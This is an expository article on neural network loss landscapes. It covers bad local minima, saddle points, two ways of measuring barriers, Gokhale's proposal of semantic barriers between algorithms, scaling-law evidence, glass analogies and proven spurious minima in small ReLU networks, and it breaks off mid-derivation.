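# Local minima and semantic barriers in neural network training

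## Minima, saddle points and barriers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to reduce the loss, which measures how poor the network's predictions are on a collection of examples. A local minimum is a setting of the weights from which no sufficiently small change reduces the loss. It is a bad local minimum if a clearly better setting exists elsewhere, and small steps alone will not lead out of it. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied whether networks have bad local minima. A more recent concern is that "semantic barriers" may lie between the algorithm a network carries out and a better one. Researchers describe both problems with landscape terms such as valleys, passes and plateaus, which can be defined exactly using a loss with only one or two weights.

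### Loss and gradient descent

A simple network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (also counted as a weight here), and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The width of a network is the number of units in each layer, so a wider network has more weights to adjust.

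The loss is a single number for how wrong the predictions are on the training data. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, use the simplest version: square the gap between the network's output and the right answer, then average over all examples. Other penalties can replace the squared gap. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the average for any penalty $\ell$ as

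$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the right answer. The same average over examples held back from training is the test loss. Since the training examples stay fixed, the loss depends on the weights alone and has a definite height at every setting of them.

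The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step length. With many examples, computing the full gradient at every step takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, for instance, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained small networks on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, using 64 per step. The estimate is right on average but off in any particular step, which in effect adds random noise to the descent.

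### One weight, two valleys

Now take an invented loss with a single weight:

$$L(w)=(w^2-1)^2+0.3w$$

The first term is zero at $w=1$ and $w=-1$ and rises to 1 halfway between them. The second term tilts the curve so that the left valley lies lower. (It also lets this loss drop below zero, which a squared error cannot do, but only differences in height matter here.)

Gradient descent starts at $w=0.5$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope there is −1.2, so the first step moves the weight to 0.62, and the second moves it to 0.74. The loss falls from 0.71 to 0.56 to 0.42, and the weight settles near 0.96, where the loss is 0.29. This is a bad local minimum, because the loss is much lower, at −0.31, near $w=-1.04$. Between the two minima, the loss peaks at 1.01 near $w=0.08$. With only one weight, any path between the minima must cross this peak, so leaving the bad minimum requires a climb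 of 1.01 − 0.29, or about 0.72.

Training that started at $w=0$ would have moved left and reached the better valley. A basin is a region of starting points from which downhill steps lead to the same low-loss area. Here the two basins meet at $w=0.08$, so if the steps are small enough, the side of that point on which training starts determines which valley it reaches.

To see the effect of SGD, suppose the training data consist of two examples, one with loss $L(w)+w$ and the other with loss $L(w)-w$. Their average is still $L(w)$, but a batch of one example adds either +1 or −1 to the slope, so the weight jitters around 0.96 instead of coming to rest there. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, lists this variation as a benefit of small batches because it can dislodge the weights from a local minimum. In this example, the variation is too small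 to do so. Between 0.96 and the top of the barrier, the slope back toward the minimum reaches a maximum of about 1.24, so even an unbroken run of leftward pushes of size 1 stalls near $w=0.75$. A long enough run of pushes of size 1.3 could carry the weight over the barrier.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. It is positive at the bottom of a valley (about 7.1 at the bad minimum) and negative at a peak (about −3.9 at the one near 0.08). With many weights, the loss has a curvature in every direction, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes them all. A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum if the loss curves upward in every direction, and a saddle point if it curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

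### A second weight

Add another weight, $v$, to the example:

$$L(w,v)=(w^2+v^2-1)^2+0.3w$$

With $v=0$ this is the old loss, and the gradient still vanishes at the same three points. What the points are has changed.

| Point $(w,v)$ | Loss | Curvature in $w$ | Curvature in $v$ | With $w$ alone | With $w$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0) | 0.29 | 7.1 | −0.31 | bad minimum | saddle point |
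| (0.08, 0) | 1.01 | −3.9 | −4.0 | top | hilltop |
| (−1.04, 0) | −0.31 | 8.9 | 0.29 | best minimum | best minimum |

The bad minimum has become a saddle point, and a path leads down from it to the best minimum. Raising $v$ from 0 to 0.28 while holding $w$ at 0.96 lowers the loss from 0.294 to 0.288 and reaches the circle of radius 1, where the first term is zero and the loss is $0.3w$. Moving left around the circle lowers the loss steadily to −0.30, and a short step outward then reaches the minimum. The loss never rises along this path, so the climb of 0.72 is no longer necessary.

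Gradient descent can be slow to leave a saddle even when there is a way down. At exactly $v=0$ the slope in $v$ is zero, and plain gradient descent would stay at the saddle forever. From $v=0.001$ it does leave, but each step multiplies $v$ by only about $1+0.31\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight needs roughly 1,500 steps to grow to 0.1, and the loss falls by less than 0.002 in that time. This is a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes although a way down exists. Someone watching only the loss could easily mistake it for a minimum. Plateaus can also form far from any saddle, wherever the slope is tiny. The chapter in Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of tanh, which flattens out for large inputs and has a slope of only 0.0013 at 4.

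*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argues that most apparent traps in large networks are saddle points. A minimum requires the loss to curve upward in every direction. If the sign of each curvature were anything like a coin flip, this would be extremely unlikely with thousands of weights. Results from statistical physics show that, for random functions, almost all points with zero gradient and high loss are saddles, and the minima lie close to the lowest loss available. To test whether networks behave the same way, Dauphin and colleagues located zero-gradient points in a small network trained on shrunken images. Points with higher loss had a larger share of directions that curved downward.

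That is decent evidence about one small network, but it does not show that bad minima are absent in general. Huang and Deng caution that the physics analogies rest on assumptions, such as independence between variables, that nobody has verified for practical networks. Proofs that deep networks have no bad minima when their units apply no nonlinear function cover only squared error. In networks deeper than three layers, some saddles also have no downward curvature, which makes them harder to leave. Even so, practitioners seldom struggle to reach low loss on the training set, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

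The ring example also has a fairly direct counterpart in real networks. Take a trained network with one hidden layer, copy one of its units, and divide the original unit's outgoing weight between the two copies. The wider network computes the same function at the same loss, for any division of the outgoing weight. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out what this does to a local minimum when the units are smooth and the loss is squared error. The single point becomes a whole flat set of zero-gradient points, and except in degenerate cases that set contains saddles. The exit opens when the two copies start to differ from each other, which a single unit could not do. (They also prove that a network's loss has no local maximum except where it is locally constant, so the hilltop in the table is a peculiarity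 of the toy.)

Dauphin and colleagues describe the same mechanism in older work on a "student" network learning to imitate a "teacher". For a long time the student's hidden units computed nearly the same thing, and the loss stayed on a plateau. Once the units began to specialise, the loss fell again along a downward-curving direction.

Extra weights can open exits, but whether they do depends on how they interact with the old ones. If the second weight had entered the loss as $L(w)+v^2$, the curvature in $v$ would be positive everywhere and the bad minimum would survive. In the analysis by Ding and colleagues, too, some of the flat sets contain true local minima as well as saddles.

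### Two measures of a barrier

People use "barrier" for at least two quantities, and they can disagree completely. The first looks only at the straight line between two settings of the weights, $a$ and $b$. Blend them in changing proportions, from all $b$ to all $a$, and record how far the loss rises above the same blend of the two end losses. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, write this straight-line barrier as

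$$B_{\text{line}}(a,b)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b\big)-\big(\lambda L(a)+(1-\lambda)L(b)\big)\Big]$$

When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. The subtraction keeps a plain slope between unequal ends from counting as a barrier. Some papers subtract the ordinary average of the two end losses instead. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks of nearly equal loss. On a steady ramp from loss 0 to loss 1, that variant would give a barrier of 0.5 even though there is no hill.

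The second quantity allows any route, straight or curved:

$$B_{\text{path}}(a,b)=\min_{\text{routes from }a\text{ to }b}\Big[\max_{\theta\text{ on the route}}L(\theta)\Big]-\max\big(L(a),L(b)\big)$$

The barrier between two minima is measured along the route whose highest loss is lowest. Its height is that highest loss minus the higher of the two end losses. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, define the best route this way and call its highest point a saddle point, since the loss falls along the route on both sides. A closely related measure, the smallest climb from a minimum to any point of lower loss, bears most directly on being trapped. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019) use it in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology* and describe it as an "obligatory penalty" for leaving the minimum.

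In the one-weight example, the path barrier is the climb of 0.72. The straight-line barrier is about 0.99 because it is measured from a sloping line between the two valleys rather than from the bad minimum. The plain-average variant gives 1.02. Barriers from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which baseline each paper subtracted. The path barrier can never exceed the straight-line barrier, since the straight line is one of the possible routes.

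With two weights, the straight-line barrier and the path barrier can differ widely. Without the tilt, the loss is $L(w,v)=(w^2+v^2-1)^2$, which is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, where the loss is 1, so the straight-line barrier is 1. A path around the circle stays at zero loss, so the path barrier is 0. The straight-line barrier also depends on which two points on the circle are compared. It is 0.25 for points 90 degrees apart and less than 0.005 for points 30 degrees apart, although the circle is equally flat everywhere.

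So a straight-line barrier does not by itself show that training is trapped. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found something similar for the line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. When they varied the data, starting point and training settings of image classifiers, a rise in loss along that line did not reliably go with worse test accuracy. Training on less data lowered or removed the rises but hurt accuracy, while making the network deeper raised them (for individual parts of the network) but improved accuracy. In one test, they restarted training from the top of the barrier in runs that had one, and the restarted networks ended up more accurate than the originals.

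Path barriers are hard to measure because nobody can check every route through a space of millions of weights. Draxler and colleagues begin with a chain of points along the straight line and bend it gradually toward lower loss, but the search can get stuck on a poor route. The highest loss on the route it finds is therefore an upper bound on the highest loss along the best route. A low route, sampled densely enough, is good evidence that the barrier is low, but failure to find one does not show that it is high. Even when the path barrier is zero, training may not follow the path. On the untilted ring, for example, the gradient is zero at every point, so it does not move the weights along the ring.

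### Small steps in weights and small steps in algorithms

All of these definitions measure distance in weights, which is a poor guide to how much a network's behaviour changes. For example, suppose a network with two weights in a row outputs $a\times b\times x$ for positive inputs $x$. The settings $a=1,\ b=1$ and $a=100,\ b=0.01$ are far apart but give identical outputs. Adding 0.01 to $b$ increases the output by 1 percent in the first setting and doubles it in the second. Large networks can be rescaled like this in every layer, and their units can also be reordered without changing the outputs. Some training methods try to correct for the mismatch between distance in weights and change in behaviour. The "natural gradient" method that Dauphin and colleagues discuss chooses each step so that the model's predictions, rather than its weights, change by a fixed amount.

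Different algorithms can still produce the same outputs. A network could add numbers by looking up memorised sums or by working through the digits and carrying. Both methods give the right answer on sums the network has memorised, so they have the same training loss there, but their results on new sums are very different. A network partway between the two, with some of the table gone and the carrying procedure only half built, might do worse on the full range of sums than a network that kept its table intact, which would be a barrier between the algorithms. Gradient descent guarantees only that the weights change a little at each step, and a small change in the weights need not correspond to any small, useful change in method.

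## The proposal that networks get trapped between algorithms

In *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (2023), the physicist Shreyas Gokhale builds a theory on this mismatch between weights and methods. He treats training as a series of hops from one internal algorithm to another and suggests that a network may have to pass through worse algorithms to reach a better one. He compares the consequences of simple assumptions with other researchers' published results and presents no new experiments.

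### From weights to a landscape of algorithms

The proposal starts from the conjecture that, for any network, some function translates groups of weights into well-formed formulas, which are strings of symbols that obey the rules of a formal language. In a network that adds, one formula might mean "if both digits are 5 or more, carry 1". A finite sequence of formulas makes an algorithm. Gokhale calls the algorithm a heuristic model if it gives a probability for every possible output on every possible input. Most heuristic models predict badly, and training is a search for one that predicts well.

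Taken literally, the conjecture is nearly trivial. A translation always exists because a network's own arithmetic (multiply by 0.37, add, replace negative sums with zero) is already an algorithm that anyone could write out as formulas. The conjecture becomes substantial only with the further idea that much coarser formulas capture what the network is doing and stay the same through many small changes in the weights. Gokhale supports this idea with work by researchers who took trained networks apart and recovered compact algorithms, including one for addition on a clock face. Their work is decent evidence that some networks contain such algorithms, but it does not provide a rule for deciding when two settings of the weights count as the same algorithm. Gokhale concedes that deriving his picture from the weights is prohibitively difficult at present.

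Heuristic models are the nodes of a graph. At any moment in training the network occupies one node, and as the weights change it can hop to another if an edge joins the two. Each node has a height, its fallibility, which measures how far the model's answers are from the truth:

$$\mathcal F(M)=\sum_{\text{all inputs }x}D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{true}}(y|x)\,\|\,P_M(y|x)\big),\qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

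The quantity $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. If an input has a single right answer, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. If several answers are acceptable, as with the next word of a sentence, the divergence is zero when the model gives each answer its true probability.

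Suppose a network has to add two digits and report only the last digit of the sum. There are 100 possible inputs and 10 possible answers. A network that has memorised 30 of the sums and gives each answer equal probability on the other 70 has a total cross-entropy loss of 70 × ln 10, or about 161. A network that has learned to add has a loss of zero.

Fallibility gives every input the same weight, however rare. This isn't a problem in the arithmetic example, which has 100 inputs. For a language model, though, "all possible inputs" includes every string of gibberish, while the test loss weights text by how often it occurs. Gokhale expects models with low fallibility to have low test loss when the training data are good, but the relationship is weaker for language than in the arithmetic example.

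A network is in a local minimum of this landscape when every neighbouring model has higher fallibility. Gokhale's corollary is that small changes to the network's algorithm "will necessarily lead to worse predictions", so the network can improve only by making a large change or crossing a semantic barrier. In the example, suppose every route from the memorised table to true addition passes through a model that has partly lost the table without learning anything to replace it. This model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on the 30 memorised sums and still 0.1 on the rest. Its fallibility is 182, so the barrier is 21.

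Gokhale then assumes how long a hop takes:

$$\tau_{ij}=\tau^0_{ij}\,e^{\beta(\mathcal F_j-\mathcal F_i)}$$

Here $\tau_{ij}$ is the waiting time for a hop from model $i$ to model $j$, $\tau^0_{ij}$ is the wait if the two were equally good, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a rise in fallibility slows the hop. The form comes from the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, in which random thermal motion carries molecules over an energy barrier. Because the dependence is exponential, the barrier of 21 multiplies the wait by about a billion if $\beta=1$, but only by about eight if $\beta=0.1$. Gokhale gives no value for $\beta$, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether a particular barrier would stop a training run.

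### Data as edges, network size as nodes

Training examples make the weights change, so Gokhale assumes that more examples allow hops between more pairs of models. In the simplest version, the average number of edges per node is proportional to the dataset size $D$. The problem is then one of percolation, the study of when the parts of a graph join up. Removing edges at random from a well-connected graph changes little at first because other routes remain, but below a critical number of edges the graph breaks into separate pieces. In Gokhale's account, a network trained on fewer than the critical number of examples, $D_c$, has no route from the model that memorises to the model that generalises, and longer training can't create one.

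Researchers had already seen such a threshold in late generalisation (or grokking), in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Gokhale argues that above the threshold, the rate of finding the general solution is proportional to the surplus of edges, $D-D_c$, so the delay is proportional to $1/(D-D_c)$. If the critical size is 1,000, increasing the training set from 1,100 to 1,200 examples halves the delay.

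*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports a newer measurement and a different-looking law. Small networks were trained on clock-face arithmetic in 384 configurations, and the time to generalise fell as $D^{-2.04}$, so doubling the data cut it to about a quarter. The two laws are hard to tell apart over a limited range of dataset sizes. Near any given $D$, the delay in Gokhale's formula falls roughly as $D^{-k}$, where $k = D/(D-D_c)$. This exponent is very large just above the threshold $D_c$, 2 at twice the threshold and close to 1 far beyond it. His formula would therefore also give a fitted exponent of about 2 for datasets around twice the threshold. With much more data, doubling the dataset would roughly halve the delay under Gokhale's formula but quarter it under Kataria's.

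The size of the network determines which nodes exist, because a larger network can carry out algorithms that a smaller one cannot. When a node is missing, so are all the edges that would have led to it, and no amount of data can replace them. Too little data, by contrast, leaves a network unable to reach a good algorithm that it has the capacity to carry out. As the network grows, one new node may complete a route to much better models, which is how Gokhale explains abilities that appear suddenly in larger networks. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) also applies percolation to emergent abilities, in transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on a formal language.

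### Barriers of many heights

The loss of large language models falls roughly as a power of the number of training steps. To explain this, Gokhale adapted a model of glass that the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud published in 1992. In Gokhale's version, the network wanders among heuristic models of about equal fallibility until it crosses a large barrier to a better group, where it wanders again. The explanation depends mainly on two assumptions, that the barrier heights follow an exponential distribution and that fallibility is inversely proportional to $N_b$, the number of barriers crossed so far.

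The chance that a barrier is higher than $h$ is then $e^{-\beta\mu h}$, where a smaller $\mu$ means that high barriers are more common. Crossing a barrier of height $h$ takes a time $\tau_0e^{\beta h}$. The wait is longer than $t$ exactly when $h$ is greater than $\ln(t/\tau_0)/\beta$, and putting that height into the first expression gives

$$P(\text{wait}>t)=\left(\frac{t}{\tau_0}\right)^{-\mu}$$

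High barriers are exponentially rare but take exponentially long to cross, and the two effects combine into a power law. When $\mu$ is below 1, the tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite. The total time for $N_b$ crossings then comes mostly from the longest few waits. The longest of $N_b$ waits is roughly the one that a wait exceeds with probability $1/N_b$, which is $\tau_0N_b^{1/\mu}$. So after $S$ training steps,

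$$S\approx\tau_0N_b^{1/\mu},\qquad N_b\approx\left(\frac{S}{\tau_0}\right)^{\mu},\qquad \mathcal F\propto\frac{1}{N_b}\propto S^{-\mu}$$

Gokhale estimated $\mu$ at about 0.1 from a published law for how language models' loss falls with more data. At that value, halving fallibility takes about 1,000 ($2^{10}$) times as many steps. Half of all waits are longer than 1,000 times $\tau_0$, and one in ten is longer than 10 billion times $\tau_0$.

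More data shortens $\tau_0$, because extra edges let the network explore each group of models faster. Gokhale assumes $\tau_0$ is proportional to $1/D$, so fallibility also falls as $D^{-\mu}$. The exponent for data should therefore equal the exponent for training steps. The law for network size contains two more free constants, which describe the shape of the graph and how the network moves on it, so it could fit almost any measured exponent.

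These arguments yield three predictions that observations could contradict:

- There is a critical dataset size, below which late generalisation never happens.
- Test loss rises for a while before late generalisation, as the network crosses a barrier.
- Loss falls with the same exponent in dataset size and in training steps.

### The exponents in current measurements

The exponents for data and steps look equal, but barriers need not be the reason. Developers usually train large language models in a single pass, so each step uses fresh text and the amount of data is the number of steps times the batch size. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) also sets dataset size equal to this product. When data and steps increase together, their exponents will agree under almost any theory. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, treat the data law as a by-product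 of a time law. They argue from theory that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as time to the power −1/3, where time is the number of steps weighted by learning rate. The training curves of the Pythia family of models fit this prediction well. For the Chinchilla models, the data exponent was 0.28 in the original analysis and 0.37 in a later refit.

Gokhale's formulas predict that fallibility falls as $(S\times D)^{-\mu}$ if $N_b$ grows as $(S/\tau_0)^\mu$ and $\tau_0$ shrinks as $1/D$. In single-pass training, $S$ and $D$ grow together, so the measured exponent should be $2\mu$. Testing whether $S$ and $D$ have the same exponent would require varying one while holding the other fixed, for instance by training for different lengths on the same repeated text.

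The estimate of 0.1 is also doubtful. It comes from a 2020 fit to the whole loss, including the part due to the unpredictability of the text itself. Fallibility excludes that part, since a perfect model scores zero, so it is fairer to compare it with the rest of the loss, which more training can reduce. Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3 applies only to this reducible loss, although they derived it from theory and held it fixed when they fitted the curves. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about eight times as much training, far less than 1,000 times.

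The trap model also predicts training curves that are far less smooth and repeatable than real ones. If $\tau_0$ is one training step, a run of a million steps would cross only about four barriers with $\mu=0.1$ and about 100 with $\mu=1/3$. In both cases, if the waits are independent, the number of crossings should vary between otherwise identical runs by nearly as much as its average, because a single long wait can take up most of a run.

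*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for something like the trap model's jumps. It tracks the loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The loss on a typical token stays on a plateau, drops over a short interval and levels off again. The times of these drops have a heavy tail that is close to a power law, and adding up the drops reproduces the smooth curve of the average loss.

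Yet the loss on a given token drops at nearly the same time in runs with different random seeds, and it tends to drop later if the token is rare or depends on distant context. If the drops came after independent random waits, their times would not match across runs. Gokhale could answer that the barriers are fixed and every run meets them in the same order. But then the barriers' heights would have to vary with word frequency, and frequency might explain the timing without any barriers. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on arithmetic problems with equal numbers at each level of difficulty. The average loss fell roughly in a straight line instead of a power law, which suggests that the mix of difficulties shapes the curve.

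Other explanations of the power law don't involve barriers. Liu and Gore trace it to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because its gradients shrink as predictions become more confident. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead calculates the data exponent from two measured properties of text: how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context, and how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. These accounts conflict, since Liu and Gore hold that the exponent hardly depends on the data. A power law alone is weak evidence for any of these explanations, including the trap model.

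### Fallibility and training loss can move apart

A more basic problem is that gradient descent responds only to the training loss. It cannot respond to fallibility, most of which usually comes from inputs the network has never seen. In the example with 30 memorised sums, the two can move in opposite directions:

| Heuristic model | Probability of right answer, 30 training sums | Probability of right answer, other 70 | Training loss | Fallibility |
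|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 161 |
| Half the table lost, no rule yet | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 182 |
| Half the table lost, rule partly built | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 133 |
| Table intact, misleading rule | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 210 |
| True addition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A move from the memorised table to the partly built rule lowers fallibility, so by Gokhale's formula it should be quick. But gradient descent would work against it, because the training loss rises from 0 to 0.69. A move to the misleading rule raises fallibility by 49 but leaves the training loss at zero, so the loss does not impede it. Only the model with half the table lost and no rule yet is a barrier in both fallibility and training loss. Gokhale notes that fallibility differs from the measured loss, but still uses it to calculate the waiting time.

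This weakens his evidence from test loss. He cites two studies in which test loss rose for a while before late generalisation, as he predicts. The rise shows that the network became worse on unseen inputs, but not that this delayed generalisation, since training loss can keep falling while test loss rises.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked directly for an obstacle between memorising and generalising by estimating how many weight settings a small transformer has at each combination of training loss and test accuracy on arithmetic tasks. They found neither a rise in training loss nor a bottleneck where suitable settings become scarce, even though the networks took a long time to generalise.

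Exponential waits occur in at least one kind of network. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) started small linear networks in a bad minimum and measured how long they took to escape through training noise. The logarithm of the escape time rose almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, as expected from the Arrhenius law. But this barrier was in the sum of the training loss and a penalty on large weights. The barrier they inferred from the escape times was 0.15, whereas the climb along the easiest route was only 0.003. They attribute the gap to the many other directions in which the weights can move. So even where waits are exponential, the climb along the easiest route may be the wrong barrier height to use in the exponent. Networks that started from ordinary random weights avoided the trap and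 converged in about ten passes through the data.

### Neighbours, routes and Gokhale's reply

Whether a heuristic model is a local minimum also depends on which models count as its neighbours. Suppose each neighbour has an independent 10 percent chance of being better. A model with 10 neighbours then has a 35 percent chance of being a local minimum, and one with 50 has about a 0.5 percent chance. If more data adds edges between models, as Gokhale proposes, it should turn many traps into ordinary stopping points, much as the second weight turned a bad minimum into a saddle in the earlier example.

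A semantic barrier depends on the available routes as well as the heights of the nodes. A new edge or node can open a lower pass but can never raise the lowest one. Gokhale's percolation argument relies on new routes opening as data and networks grow, but his trap model leaves these routes out. He argues there that barriers do not depend on the amount of data or the size of the network because the fallibility of each heuristic model does not.

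He also assumes the hop rates instead of deriving them from gradient descent, as he acknowledges. He argues that several predictions depend only on the shape of the graph. The critical dataset size and the sudden appearance of abilities in larger networks would follow from missing edges and nodes, whatever the hop rates were. He needs the exponential waits mainly to get realistic exponents for data.

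That is a fair defence of the graph, but it gives little support to the idea of semantic barriers. Below the critical dataset size, a network is stuck because no edge leads onward, regardless of the nodes' heights. A confirmed threshold would therefore be just as compatible with a landscape that has no barriers.

No study appears to have mapped such a graph in a real network or measured a semantic barrier between two known algorithms. Measuring a barrier looks feasible on small arithmetic tasks. Researchers can list every input, so they could calculate fallibility exactly at each training step and see whether it rises where training stalls. Comparing it with the training loss at the same steps would show which of the two, if either, is the barrier. Mapping the graph's edges would be much harder, because it requires knowing which algorithms a network could have switched to but did not.

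### The comparison with glass

When a liquid cools too fast to crystallise, it becomes a glass, with its molecules in a disordered arrangement. A glass has only slightly more energy than the crystal, but its properties are quite different, and it almost never crystallises without outside intervention. Gokhale suggests that large language models could be similar. Their test loss might be close to the best possible while they lack a particular ability, because the algorithm for it lies beyond barriers that training does not cross. A larger network might have the capacity for that algorithm and still never reach it. In that case, developers would have to change the training settings or the learning method.

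He also points to a numerical resemblance between language models and glasses. In Bouchaud's model, $\mu$ below 1 means that the material is colder than its glass transition. The energy of simulated glasses falls as time to the power of about −0.144, which is close in magnitude to his estimate of 0.1 for language models. If the exponent is nearer 1/3, the match is much weaker, although $\mu$ would still be below 1.

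Direct comparisons have found only some of the behaviour of glass in neural networks. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) compared image classifiers during training with a standard mathematical model of glass. Both showed ageing, changing more slowly the longer they had been running. But the large networks appeared to slow down because their loss became flat in more and more directions, and it eventually approached zero, while the model glass stayed well above its lowest energy. Ageing appeared even in a very wide network close to a type that, according to earlier proofs, has no barriers when wide enough, so ageing is poor evidence of barriers. When the researchers cut that network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, it did behave like a glass, and its loss levelled off above zero.

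Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, looked for more signs of glassy behaviour in about 10,000 networks. They saw ageing when the noise was weak. They did not see caging, in which particles are temporarily trapped by their neighbours, or the relaxation times that grow without limit as a glass cools.

Both studies tracked the weights and the training loss, so they would miss the case that worries Gokhale, in which a network has excellent training loss but a poor algorithm. Zhang and colleagues studied arithmetic networks that come closer to this case. They compare the networks' memorising state to a glass that slowly relaxes into a better arrangement, with no barrier in between. A glass left to itself almost never becomes a crystal, but on two of the three tasks the networks did reach the general solution in ordinary training. On the third task they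 never did, but even the most common kind of low-loss weight setting for that task failed to generalise, so a trap is not needed to explain the failure.

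## Small networks with proven traps, and what extra width does

Nobody could locate the minima of the large networks in the studies of glass, but in very small networks mathematicians can find the minima exactly and prove what kind they are. The simplest trap occurs with only one unit and two training examples.

The unit outputs $\max(0, wx+b)$, and the examples are $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, so $w=1$, $b=0$ fits both perfectly. Suppose training starts at $w=-1$, $b=0$. The sums $wx+b$ are −1 and −2, so the unit outputs zero both times and the mean squared error is $(1^2+2^2)/2=2.5$. After any small change to $w$ or $b$, both sums are still negative and both outputs are still zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and the loss stays at 2.5 however long training runs. Using random batches makes no difference, because each example's gradient is zero.

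This "dead" unit sits in a bad local minimum that is flat and has no barrier around it. Raising $w$ from −1 to 0 leaves the loss at 2.5, and raising it from 0 to 1 reduces the loss to zero. The path barrier to the perfect fit is therefore zero (the straight-line barrier is 1.25). Training is stuck only because the slope is zero until $w$ reaches 0.

If $w$ and $b$ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 45 percent of starts are dead. A network that adds up ten such units is completely dead in only about one start in 3,000, so width helps here only by making it likely that at least one unit responds. A unit that responds can get stuck too. At $w=3$, $b=-4$, the unit gives the right answer for the second example and zero for the first. The gradient is zero again, this time at a loss of 0.5.

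The single-unit example shows that bad minima exist and that gradient descent can end in them. It gives little evidence that bad minima are a problem for networks in practical use, which have many units and rarely lose all of them at once.

### A trap with walls all round

In a strict minimum, the loss rises in every direction. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that strict bad minima exist in a setting that looks about as favourable as possible. A "student" network of $n$ units learns to copy a "teacher" network of $k$ units, and both simply add up their units' outputs:

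$$L(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\frac12\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,w_i\cdot x)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,v_j\cdot x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $w_i$ and $v_j$ are the weight vectors of the student's and teacher's units. The teacher's vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The average is over inputs $x$ drawn from a normal distribution, so there is no finite training set to memorise. A student with at least $k$ units can reach zero loss by copying the teacher's vectors.

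Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times at each combination of sizes up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a verified bad minimum.

| Units in teacher | Student of the same width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
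| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94.0% | not run | not run |

When the student and teacher have equal width, bad minima go from rare to usual as the networks grow. Adding one unit to the student removed most of them for small teachers, and adding two removed all of them in these runs. But with one extra unit, the share of trapped runs also rises steeply from about 14 units on, so two extra units may well be too few for much larger teachers.

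A run that merely appears to have stopped could be on a plateau, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that these were minima. They took each end point $w$ and bounded the loss at a distance $t$ from it in any direction $u$:

$$L(w+tu)\;\ge\;L(w)-\varepsilon t+\frac{\lambda}{2}t^2-\frac{B}{6}t^3$$

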